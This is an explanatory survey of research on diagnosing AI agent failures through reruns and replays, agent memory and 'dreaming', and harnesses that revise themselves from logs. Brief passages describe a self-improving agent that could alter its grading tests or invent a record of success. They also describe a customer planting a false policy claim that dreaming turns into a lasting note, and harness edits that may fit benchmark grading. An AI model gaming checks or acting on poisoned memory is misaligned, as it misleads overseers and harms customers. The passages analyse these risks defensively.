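In the last method, the system also received an instruction suited to the type of fault, so the gain didn't come only from choosing the right step. Restarts are unreliable evidence whether they succeed or fail. When Luan and colleagues restarted 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In another case, a restarted system still didn't find the records it needed to answer a question about snow in Chicago, but it reached the accepted answer by relying on general weather patterns.

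Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added a placebo. They built a simulated online shop and measured the value of a correction as:

repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after repeating the original action

In one study, researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and a replacement action. The corrections raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant. As a placebo, the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, and 28% of those reruns succeeded. Without this comparison, such successes could be wrongly attributed to a model's diagnosis.

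A correction can be useful even if it comes after the original mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed.

Canale and Soulis also compared diagnosing a run after it ended with intervening during it. The models that intervened live weren't told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed runs afterwards but by only 31 when it intervened live, while three other models showed no clear difference between the two. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early by making the agent read another document, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later.

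Reruns can also test a diagnosis that came from reading the log. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by running each corrected version three times. Across three sets of research and assistant tasks, the reruns confirmed about 21% of 234 diagnoses, partly confirmed 7% and refuted 20%. One refuted diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a file, when it had already opened that file. Results for the remaining 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. For example, one agent had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page.

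Some reported repairs are only predictions. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, count 555 repairs among 1,299 failures, but they reran the changed steps only for programming tasks. For the other 354 repairs, a model predicted the outcome.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) prove in *VERSE* that rereading ambiguous evidence can't replace a rerun, which is consistent with the limit set by the data-processing inequality. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Let β measure how similar the evidence would be under the two causes, where 0 means the evidence identifies the cause and 1 means it is equally likely under both. However often an analyst rereads that evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least λ(1 − λ)β². If the causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, that chance is at least 16%. Executing three checks, each with results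 that have a similarity of at most 0.5 under the two causes, could reduce it to 5% or less.

### What has to be saved

An ordinary log usually isn't enough to restart a run. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because the published logs contained only the agents' messages. Luan and colleagues save the task, the starting state, the settings, and every request to a model or tool with its result and position in the sequence. During a replay, their system returns the recorded results until it reaches the chosen step, and stops if a request differs from the record. Replays reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for restarts.

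The saved state has to include the memory of running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding agents restore only the files, which then no longer match the running programs. Saving the files alone takes 10 to 100 milliseconds with common tools, while saving the memory of a virtual machine takes 0.2 to 2 seconds.

It is easy to leave the position in the random number sequence out of a snapshot, and a restored run can then differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the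 random number position, and all 24 states matched once the researchers saved it. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the error, as would comparing final scores, which never differed.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps when they replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld. With the original settings, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and final result. Resetting the random numbers before each step raised this to 68. Most mismatches were in text about when a login expired, and the database was still correct. But two replays that passed every check could respond differently to the next action. In one case, the same login worked after one replay and failed after the other.

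Hosted models can give different answers to identical input even at a temperature of zero, so a team using one can't expect to repeat a particular run exactly. It can still compare success rates over many reruns.

### Surroundings that nobody can restore

An agent's tools often reach systems that the shop doesn't control. *Planarian* (2026) can save and restore the state of remote services as well as local files, but it can run several alternatives side by side only if the service supports separate copies. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves whole environments for agents that use a screen, including the browser's memory, and compares what the agent sees before and after restoring them. It warns that a match doesn't guarantee that later events will be the same when outside services are involved. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it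 had answered in the original run.

People can't return to an earlier state either. A customer who has received 60 euros will not respond to a refusal as they would have on 23 March, and a replay connected to the real payment tool could pay them twice. The shop can simulate the customer and the payment tool instead, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulations are.

The effects of a different choice are even harder to estimate in a market, because one change can affect everybody's behaviour. If Bing displays ads differently, advertisers may change their bids, which changes the ads that other users see. Bottou and colleagues could estimate the immediate effect of a change on clicks, but only by assuming that users and advertisers didn't react to it.

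### Varying decisions on purpose

If the shop can't restore a situation, it can prepare for later analysis by having the agent make some choices at random and log the probability of each. The log will then contain results for the alternatives, and no hidden cause can explain the differences between them, because the choices were random.

Bottou and colleagues tested this on Bing. An ad needed a minimum score to appear above the search results, and they multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million result pages collected over five weeks, they estimated what would have happened with other minimum scores. They checked one estimate by lowering the minimum by about 18% for a separate group of pages, and the results closely matched the estimate. The random variation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no statistically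 significant effect on clicks or revenue.

The test can cost much more if the alternative is bad. Suppose immediate refunds are right 60% of the time, and the shop wants to know how often refunds would be right if the agent didn't look up the order. If the true rate is 40%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 requests and causes about 74 extra mistakes. If each extra mistake is a wrong refund of 60 euros, the test costs over 4,400 euros. Halving the margin of error would cost four times as much.

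The shop needs fewer runs if it varies only one decision in each, because the weights then don't multiply over the whole task. The log shows what happens when the agent changes that decision and otherwise continues as usual. This comparison is needed to call a single step a fault, but it can't be used to evaluate a policy that changes every step.

Some choices are too dangerous to vary. Bottou and colleagues exclude ways of placing ads that are known to attract fraud, and a shop would not approve large refunds at random to find out how many customers were lying. The shop would have to study those choices in a simulation or forbid them with a fixed rule.

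## What agents gain by rewriting their notes from past sessions

Once the shop knows why its agent refunded order 5127, the easiest fix is to give the agent a note to read before handling another refund. An agent can write such notes itself by rereading its past sessions. Doing so has raised scores in several experiments, but most of the helpful notes contained facts about the task, and fewer corrected a fault in how the agent worked.

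### From Reflexion to dreaming

Reflexion (2023), an early method, stores a lesson in words after a failed attempt, as *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The agent reads the lesson before it tries again. In 2025, researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed *sleep-time compute*, in which a model uses the idle time between conversations to reorganise the information it already has. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's research on memory, presents this as the background to dreaming.

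Anthropic launched a feature called dreaming in May 2026 as a preview for developers who run agents on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the feature looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and a team's shared preferences. In *Agentic AI*, kenhuangus explains that each run takes one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions and produces a second store. The new store merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated or contradicted ones and adds new findings. The original store doesn't change, so a bad run can't destroy good notes. The developer can let the new notes take effect automatically or have a person review them first.

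SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts dreaming with compaction, which shortens one long conversation so that a single agent can continue it. Dreaming can compare sessions from many agents. If each of the shop's agents has misread a date once, no single agent has seen a pattern, but a process that reads all their sessions could find one. OpenAI also uses the name "dreaming" for a background process that updates ChatGPT's memory from many conversations, according to its June description, quoted in Reece (2026).

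According to Anthropic's announcement, the legal software company Harvey's agent completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in the company's own tests. It must have completed at most about 17% of the tasks without dreaming, and an agent that started above that rate could not improve sixfold. The lessons that Harvey's agent noted included workarounds for problems with particular file types and tools.

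### Extracting lessons from a trace

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, set out a complete procedure for turning traces into notes. Suppose an agent tries to buy something online, fails at the checkout because the account has no payment method, adds one and succeeds. The procedure, which relies on a language model for much of the analysis, goes as follows:

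1. It sorts the agent's written reasoning into analysis, planning, checking and reflection.
2. It decides whether the task succeeded. If nobody has recorded the result, it infers the result from the agent's own remarks.
3. It traces the result back to particular decisions. The immediate cause of the failed checkout was the missing payment method, but the root cause was that the agent didn't check for one beforehand.
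4. It writes a tip, such as "if checkout fails for lack of a payment method, add one and retry". It can also learn from a success without errors, or from one that took too many steps, such as emptying a shopping cart item by item when a single command would do.
5. It removes details that apply only to one task, groups similar tips and merges duplicates. Each tip keeps a link to the trace it came from.
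6. Before a new task, it selects the relevant tips and adds them to the agent's instructions.

Fang and colleagues tested this on new tasks in AppWorld. The share of scenarios completed rose by up to 14.3 percentage points. On complex tasks it rose by 28.5 points, a relative increase of 149%, which implies a rise from about 19% to 48%.

The second step could go wrong on order 5127, because the payment tool reported success and the agent had no reason to suspect a mistake. Without the complaint from the accounts team, the procedure might classify the session as a success and produce a tip to count from the date of the last update. The shop could at least use the link to the original trace to find and delete the tip later.

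### What Claude models choose to write down

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) tests what notes and dreaming each contribute. The fullest outside account of the experiments is *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

In one experiment, Claude models answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each question they learned the correct answer and could write a note. Each question began in a new session, so only the notes carried over. Suppose a model includes cancelled orders in a month's sales, and the grader marks the answer wrong. To learn from this, the model has to record the error, guess the cause, test the guess and write a rule about cancelled orders.

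Older models often stopped partway through the process. Sonnet 4.6 guessed at causes but did not test its guesses, which it left scattered across files. Opus 4.7 collected its notes in one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the process. Most of its notes stated a rule and how it had confirmed it, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about problems it had encountered.

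Park gives the average scores:

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

These gains are large, but the models received the correct answer after every question. The shop's agent would rarely get such reliable outside feedback.

When the researchers told the models to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of keeping notes. This may be because a failure only rules out one way of querying the database, while a confirmed answer shows a way that works. PRODIGY could rely more on failures because it already had a complete theory of its domain.

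A different instruction helped Sonnet 4.6, an older model that read its notes before answering less than half the time. When the researchers told it to read them first and to test its guesses about what had gone wrong, its score almost doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without being told to.

Another experiment used *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which players explore a map and earn badges. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. It made a file for every battle, item and character it met, and many went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Fable 5, a much newer model, had earned four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as its location, and kept plans and rules it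 had worked out.

Fable 5 would probably have played better with any kind of notes, so the badges don't measure the value of brief notes. Not all of its rules were well supported either. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. But catching depends partly on chance. If each throw had a one-in-three chance of success, the next one could have worked with the old timing.

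### Correcting a note against the transcript

A wrong note can mislead every later session that relies on it. In *Pokémon Red*, the player must enter a cave on the west side of Mount Moon and come out on the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto an earlier path. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark, but wrongly noted that the building was on the east side and concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had just walked too far west.

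The researchers ran dreaming on the folder that contained this note. Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. When it continued playing with the corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain and reached the next city. With the original note, it fell back to the earlier path three times, retreated to a previous town and never reached the city.

机器之心 describes a single successful case, which can't show how often dreaming finds errors or introduces new ones. The case does show why the original log is worth keeping. Claude wrote the false note by a slip, then interpreted new evidence during the game to fit it. The transcript still contained what Claude had seen before writing the note, whereas a process that reread only the notes would have had nothing to check them against.

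### Building a map of many files

Anthropic also used dreaming to build a *wiki*, a set of linked pages where Claude collects information by topic. The source was about 350,000 internal files (420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. In up to 128 sessions, each continuing from the previous one, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals.

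The researchers then asked 25 questions about the files and scored the answers against a list of criteria. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the criteria after 2 dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. With only a search tool for the original files, it met 53%. With both, the score rose from 54% to 61%.

The wiki was therefore worse than search as a replacement for the files, but useful alongside search. When Claude used both, the wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Whether it saves more tokens than it takes to build depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, building the wiki would take 64 million tokens, and it would save that many after 3,200 questions. A company that expects fewer questions might still want the wiki because it improves the answers.

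The benefit varied with the task. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a search could usually find the answer in a single document, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 wiki pages totalling 203 kilobytes, which were so detailed that they summarised almost nothing.

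A system can also load a few notes at the start of every session, so that the agent doesn't have to search for them or know they exist. But these notes take up space in every session, and a mistake in them affects every task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file and uses them as an index to the rest of its notes.

### Raw logs against digested notes

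Anthropic's results don't show whether an agent needs digested notes if it can search its complete history well. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, December 2026) reports a test by Hatchery, a software vendor, of agents that could search their own event logs and query them with SQL, a standard database language. These agents matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and stronger models benefited more from this access. Dreaming gave strong models no gain over the raw log.

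Kumar's explanation is that anyone who writes a summary has to guess what later tasks will need. An agent that searches the log can wait until it knows the question. For example, an agent summarising order 5127 might write "refunded late by mistake" and leave out that the record was updated on 18 March. That date would matter if the shop later suspected that updates were causing the errors.

Hatchery has a commercial interest in the result, but academic tests support part of it. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to search an agent's full history, stored as a plain text file. On one test of recall, it answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly, while methods that discarded or summarised the history got at most 21% right. On longer research tasks, which depend less on exact recall, it beat a summarising method by 8.8 percentage points.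 Their system also keeps a summary of recent work, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent can do without one.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, compared 11 memory systems with *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, which simply finds relevant passages in the raw history and gives them to the model. They define the value of a memory system as:

net value = memory benefit − memory tax

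The benefit is the share of questions that only the memory system gets right, and the tax is the share that only RAG gets right. If the memory system alone answers 8 of 100 questions correctly and RAG alone answers 15, the net value is −7 percentage points. Across three benchmarks and three models, the memory systems scored below RAG in 90 of 99 comparisons, usually at a much higher cost. He and colleagues did not test Anthropic's dreaming, but their result is consistent with Claude's lower score when it used the wiki alone.

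These tests mainly measure whether an agent can find information when asked for it, but the shop needs its agent to apply a lesson without a reminder. A customer asking for a refund won't mention that the agent once confused two dates, and an agent that doesn't know about the problem has no reason to search for it.

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested this difference. A very simple memory did as well as elaborate ones on two standard recall benchmarks and better on a third. The paper then presented 100 scenarios in which an agent had to apply a rule or pattern from memory that the request didn't mention. No system did best on all of them. One that stored separate facts was better at applying rules, while the simple memory, which stored summaries of whole passages, was better at continuing a pattern from earlier examples. The simple memory often found the right rule, but the model didn't act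 on it. Showing the rule more prominently largely solved this.

The strongest case for rewritten notes is that they give the agent a lesson when it needs it. The log can supply details and the evidence for correcting the notes when they are wrong. Hatchery's proposed design similarly builds summaries at several levels on top of a log that nobody can alter.

Even complete logs may be of little use when good records of the work already exist. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that agents working on software gained nothing from searching transcripts of past sessions when they had other sources of context. Analysing the transcripts automatically to improve that context also helped little unless a person took part. theahura's company had built a product around searching transcripts, so this result went against its interests. The transcripts probably added little because the code already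 contains most of what earlier sessions achieved.

### Notes that are out of date or wrong

A note can be correct when the agent writes it and become harmful later. If the shop extends its refund window from 14 to 30 days, an agent that still has the old note may refuse valid refunds, even though it would have followed the new policy if it had no notes.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition for this. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit of the notes that are still correct. Keeping every note is worse than having no memory if:

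ξη > b

If the agent retrieves an outdated note for 30% of requests and follows it 80% of the time, the note causes errors in 24% of requests. If the remaining notes prevent errors in 15% of requests, the agent would make fewer errors without any notes.

They tested this by changing which tool or answer was correct partway through a series of tasks. Their own system, TEPA, withdraws a note once enough new evidence contradicts it, but keeps a copy for later inspection. The table shows success rates after the change:

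| Test | Keep every note | No memory | Withdraw contradicted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool, simulated | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Choosing a tool, with real files | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| Following a user's preferences | 13.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| Answering questions about updated facts | 58.3% | Not tested | 89.0% |

Keeping every note worked well while the facts stayed the same. In the first three tests, fixed programs, which can't detect that a note looks old, chose the actions. The last test used a language model, which might be better at this, but it still scored about 31 points lower when the memory kept every fact.

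TEPA judges each note with a simple estimate:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Here s is the number of times evidence has supported the note, and f is the number of times it has contradicted the note. TEPA withdraws the note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, a note with 10 supporting cases would survive 24 contradictions. TEPA therefore also withdraws the note if fewer than about a third of recent cases support it.

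Replacing an old note with the latest fact worked equally well in the last test, where the agent saw each new fact directly. This method failed when the agent had to discover which tool now worked, because the old note stayed until the agent happened to find a replacement. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required combining several facts, and it depends on identifying when two notes are about the same thing.

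Repeated rewriting can damage notes even if the facts don't change. *Useful memories become faulty* reports that scores on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, rose over about 20 updates to the notes, then fell below the score without notes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score fell from 0.64 with notes from 8 examples to 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as without notes. Starting with good notes written by a stronger model didn't prevent the decline.

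Anthropic's wiki, by contrast, improved over 128 sessions. One possible reason is that Anthropic's agents checked their pages against the original files. If agents work only from their own summaries, small losses add up. A detail with a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

Notes can also spread bad habits, as in MemEvoBench's example of refunds for lost parcels. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that agents closely follow the past experiences they retrieve, and that storing experiences without checking them passes on errors. A customer could also take advantage of this by falsely writing that the shop always accepts returns within 60 days. If dreaming turned that claim into a note, the note could affect every later customer, so notes should record who made each claim.

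*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers concentrate more on collecting and retrieving information than on controlling, recovering or discarding it. A person who approves the output of a dreaming run can catch some errors, but may not notice that a plausible rule is based on only one session. To notice this, the reviewer would need to see the source of each change as well as the new text.

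### Storing lessons in the weights

The agent has to find and follow a note every time it needs one. Training the model on the lesson could remove that step. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published in October 2026, adds a sleep phase in which a language model integrates new knowledge so that it can keep learning facts and improving its reasoning after its release. A central difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material makes a model lose earlier abilities.

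This differs from dreaming, despite the similar names. A reviewer can read a changed note before approving it, but can't read a change to the weights. The shop would have to test the retrained model on many requests, including ones unrelated to refunds. A shop that rents its model may not be able to change the weights at all.

Training works better for lessons that rarely change and apply to many tasks, such as checking which date a rule refers to. The shop could first keep such a lesson as a note and train it into the model only after the note has helped for some time.

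### Diagnosing faults and remembering facts

A note about the refund rule or a note about the agent's tendency to confuse dates could have prevented the refund on order 5127. Only the note about dates could also help with warranties, subscriptions or another shop's orders, because it describes a fault in the agent rather than a fact about the shop.

Most of the gains in these experiments seem to come from facts in the notes. Harvey's agents remembered how to handle certain file types. Claude's wiki contained information about a company's documents, and the agents that wrote it were not analysing their own decisions. In the database experiment, the best notes combined rules about the data with answers to earlier questions. A record of failures alone helped much less.

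A test called Continual-ARC, described in *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), separates the two kinds more clearly. Agents solved small puzzles that later returned with new inputs, so they could reuse their methods but not their answers. Each mistake or request for an example used up part of a budget. One agent loaded its notes nearly every time a puzzle returned, but the notes held general advice and didn't reduce how much of the budget it used. When researchers told the agents to store one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could have saved.

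This is evidence against vague advice, not against diagnosis. "Think carefully about dates" would probably not have helped with order 5127 either, but "before paying, write down the delivery date and count from it" might have. The instruction that almost doubled Sonnet 4.6's score also corrected a specific weakness in how the model worked. But the researchers, not the model, had found that weakness, and newer models hardly had it.

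Anthropic reports one case in which Claude made such a diagnosis itself. Several agents were building a wiki about a set of contracts and kept overwriting one another's entries in a shared table. A legal briefing based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. The researchers had Claude examine the failures, revise the building instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, one agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, and coverage rose. Claude worked from a list of the missing facts, so this success also depended on outside feedback.

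The shop could measure the two effects separately by giving one copy of its agent only the facts from past sessions and another only the lessons about its mistakes. Both copies would then handle orders for a second shop with different rules. Facts about the first shop should be useless there, so any improvement in the second copy would have to come from those lessons.

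## What agents gain by rewriting their own instructions and code from past runs

Several systems now have a language model study logs of an agent's past runs, then revise the agent's instructions and the code in its harness. Unlike a note, this code runs every time. These systems have raised scores on many benchmarks, especially when the original harness was simple. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the logs, or whether one improvement makes the next one easier.

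### How Self-Harness works

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe an agent that revises its own harness without help from engineers or a stronger model. The model's weights stay the same throughout. The researchers divide the tasks into a held-in set, whose traces the agent can learn from, and a held-out set, whose traces it never sees. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks, and the benchmark's own tests mark each run as a pass or a fail.
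2. The system sorts the failed held-in runs into groups. Two runs belong together only if they match on what the tests rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general weakness it revealed. Two runs that both ran out of time could therefore be in different groups, because one kept repeating a failed command and the other never stopped exploring.
3. The same model receives these groups, along with examples of behaviour to preserve and a summary of earlier edits. It proposes several small changes, each aimed at one weakness.
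4. The system tests each change on both sets of tasks, running every task twice. It merges the changes that pass into the next version of the harness.

Let Δ<sub>in</sub> and Δ<sub>out</sub> be the changes in the number of passes on the two sets. The system keeps an edit only if:

Δ<sub>in</sub> ≥ 0, Δ<sub>out</sub> ≥ 0 and max(Δ<sub>in</sub>, Δ<sub>out</sub>) > 0

An edit that gains five passes on one set and loses one on the other fails this test, even though the total rises.

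The original harness had only a short set of instructions and basic tools for files and commands. The researchers tried it with three models on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and AppWorld. The table shows the percentage of held-out attempts that passed before and after the revisions:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
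|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Some of these gains are too large to be chance, but GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra pass in 66 attempts. All nine results are also somewhat inflated, because scores on the held-out tasks partly determined which edits were kept. Suppose a worthless edit has a 40% chance of raising the number of passes on each set, a 40% chance of lowering it and a 20% chance of leaving it unchanged. The rule would accept that edit 32% of the time, and the recorded score would rise even though the agent was no better.

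The harness edits for MiniMax and Qwen correct faults in how the agents worked, which few of the helpful memory notes did. MiniMax often explored for too long and finished without producing the required file. Its revised harness includes an instruction to create a first version early, and interrupts it after 50 tool messages with an instruction to take the smallest remaining step. In one task under the original harness, Qwen wrote a required program, repeatedly failed to edit it, and then deleted it. Its revised harness adds an instruction after a failed tool call to create whatever file is missing.

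GLM-5's large gain on AppWorld came from a harness with two new rules. The first requires the agent to read every page of a list before changing any records. In a payment task, the original agent read only the first page of transactions, while the revised one found and changed all 12 records. The second rule bars the agent from returning a written answer when a task only asks for an action. This rule may mostly reflect how AppWorld grades answers, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some edits may reflect the benchmark.

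### What full traces add

Self-Harness gives the model an organised account of its failures rather than the raw logs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a folder with the code, scores and complete traces of every earlier version of a harness. The agent searches the folder, decides what went wrong and writes a new version. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round, and one evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of logs.

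To find out whether the traces helped, Lee, Nair and colleagues removed them. The task was to improve a harness for sorting texts into categories, such as deciding which crime a case description involved. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting harnesses:

| What the coding agent could read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
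| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that the log itself contributes to the improvement. Summaries barely raised the median, which fits Kumar's argument against them. Trying many harnesses without learning from earlier ones didn't explain the gain either, since independent proposals reached a median of 34.0% and a best score of 44.2% with the same number of evaluations. These accuracies appear to come from the examples used in the search, but the chosen harness also scored 48.6% on separate test examples, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people.

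One of the searches shows how a trace can help. Two early versions combined different repairs with the same change to the instructions, and both did worse than before. The coding agent identified the shared change as the likely cause and tested the repairs without it. It eventually made a safer addition to the original harness, and the result was the best version in that search.

Other results suggest that full traces aren't always necessary. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five models improve harnesses for four benchmarks over 180 runs. The models requested full traces in only seven runs and relied mainly on a summary of the score for each task. Models that spent more of their actions reading results tended to achieve smaller gains, but reading may not have been the cause, since a model might read more because it was stuck. A list of failed tasks may be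 enough when the cause of each failure is easy to guess.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, was a forerunner of these systems. It keeps an archive of coding agents that have modified their own code, and later rounds can branch from the stored versions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, explain that the same code solves the programming tasks and edits itself. A better file-editing tool could therefore, in principle, help with both. They also recommend making logs and grading scripts read-only for the agent. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by altering the tests or inventing a record of success, and later rounds would learn from the false record.

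### Log analysis compared with extra attempts

A search for a better harness runs the same tasks many times, and an agent that gets more attempts will usually solve more tasks anyway. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method could make five attempts per task. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved by three models, first without access to the tests and then with the tests available to guide revisions and pick out a successful attempt:

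| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Revise one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revise a separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

On average, revising the harness never did better than the best method that left it unchanged. The researchers then revised a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on 34 others. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revision.

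This result is hard to reconcile with Self-Harness's gains on nearly the same benchmark. One explanation is that the models in Wang's experiment were stronger and so probably had fewer failures that a better harness could fix. They solved more than half of the tasks with the original harness, while those in Self-Harness solved between 18% and 46%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also kept their test tasks out of the search entirely, which Self-Harness did not.

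The same number of attempts can cost different amounts in practice, because the shop would pay for a harness search once but for extra attempts on every request. Extra attempts are also useful only for the parts of a decision that the agent can try out before acting, since the shop can't refund a customer five times and keep the best result.

A revised harness may work by making more attempts at each task. In one run by Ursekar and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 revised a harness for answering questions about a company's documents. The last three versions raised the number of parallel attempts at each question from three to four, then five, then six. A comparison should therefore also count the computation the finished harness uses.

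Revising the harness did give the best results on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, and the score depends on how efficiently an agent plays compared with people. In tests by Wang's team that allowed 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write new tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. The agents wrote tools that compared one screen with the next or marked possible routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100.

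These games give frequent feedback and leave much room for improvement. They are also unfamiliar, so a tool written early in a game can remain useful for hundreds of actions. However, the agents changed their harnesses while playing, so the result is better evidence for analysing a log during a task than for waiting until the end.

### Whether improvements transfer

A revised harness is more useful if it also works on new tasks and with other models. Ursekar and colleagues measure improvement as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a revision closes, much as Mayne and colleagues measured the value of explanations. After the search, Ursekar's team tested every revised harness with two models that the search hadn't used. On three of the four benchmarks, every harness kept only part of its gain. On the fourth, GAIA, the original harness didn't work at all, so any working replacement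 improved on it.

Some of the loss is expected because models have different weaknesses. Self-Harness produced different edits for each of its three models, and a rule that stops MiniMax from exploring for too long might interrupt a model that uses the time well. A team that changes models should retest its old corrections.

Lee, Nair and colleagues found that their automatically designed harnesses transferred to new tasks to some extent. Their harness for sorting texts averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed harness. Another harness, which finds solved problems similar to a new mathematics problem, raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points across five models, four of which were not used to design it. But an ordinary keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points, only 1.3 points less.

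Hiding the details of individual failures can encourage general lessons. In Geng and Liu's *Parthenon Law* (2026), a system for legal work, one component grades documents and another proposes changes to the harness. The system removes the grading criteria, client names and facts of the case from failed runs before the second component receives them. That component might propose checking every deadline against the source documents, but it can't store the correct deadline for a particular client.

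The complete framework raised accuracy by 7.4 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the model. It also included 14 checking tools and more than 1,200 written procedures, so these figures don't show how much the learning process contributed.

### Whether improvements pay for themselves

Revisions can slow an agent down, because every new rule adds text for the model to read and every new check takes time. This is a modern version of PRODIGY's utility problem. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a system adds a rule after each failure, its instructions keep growing and may contradict one another.

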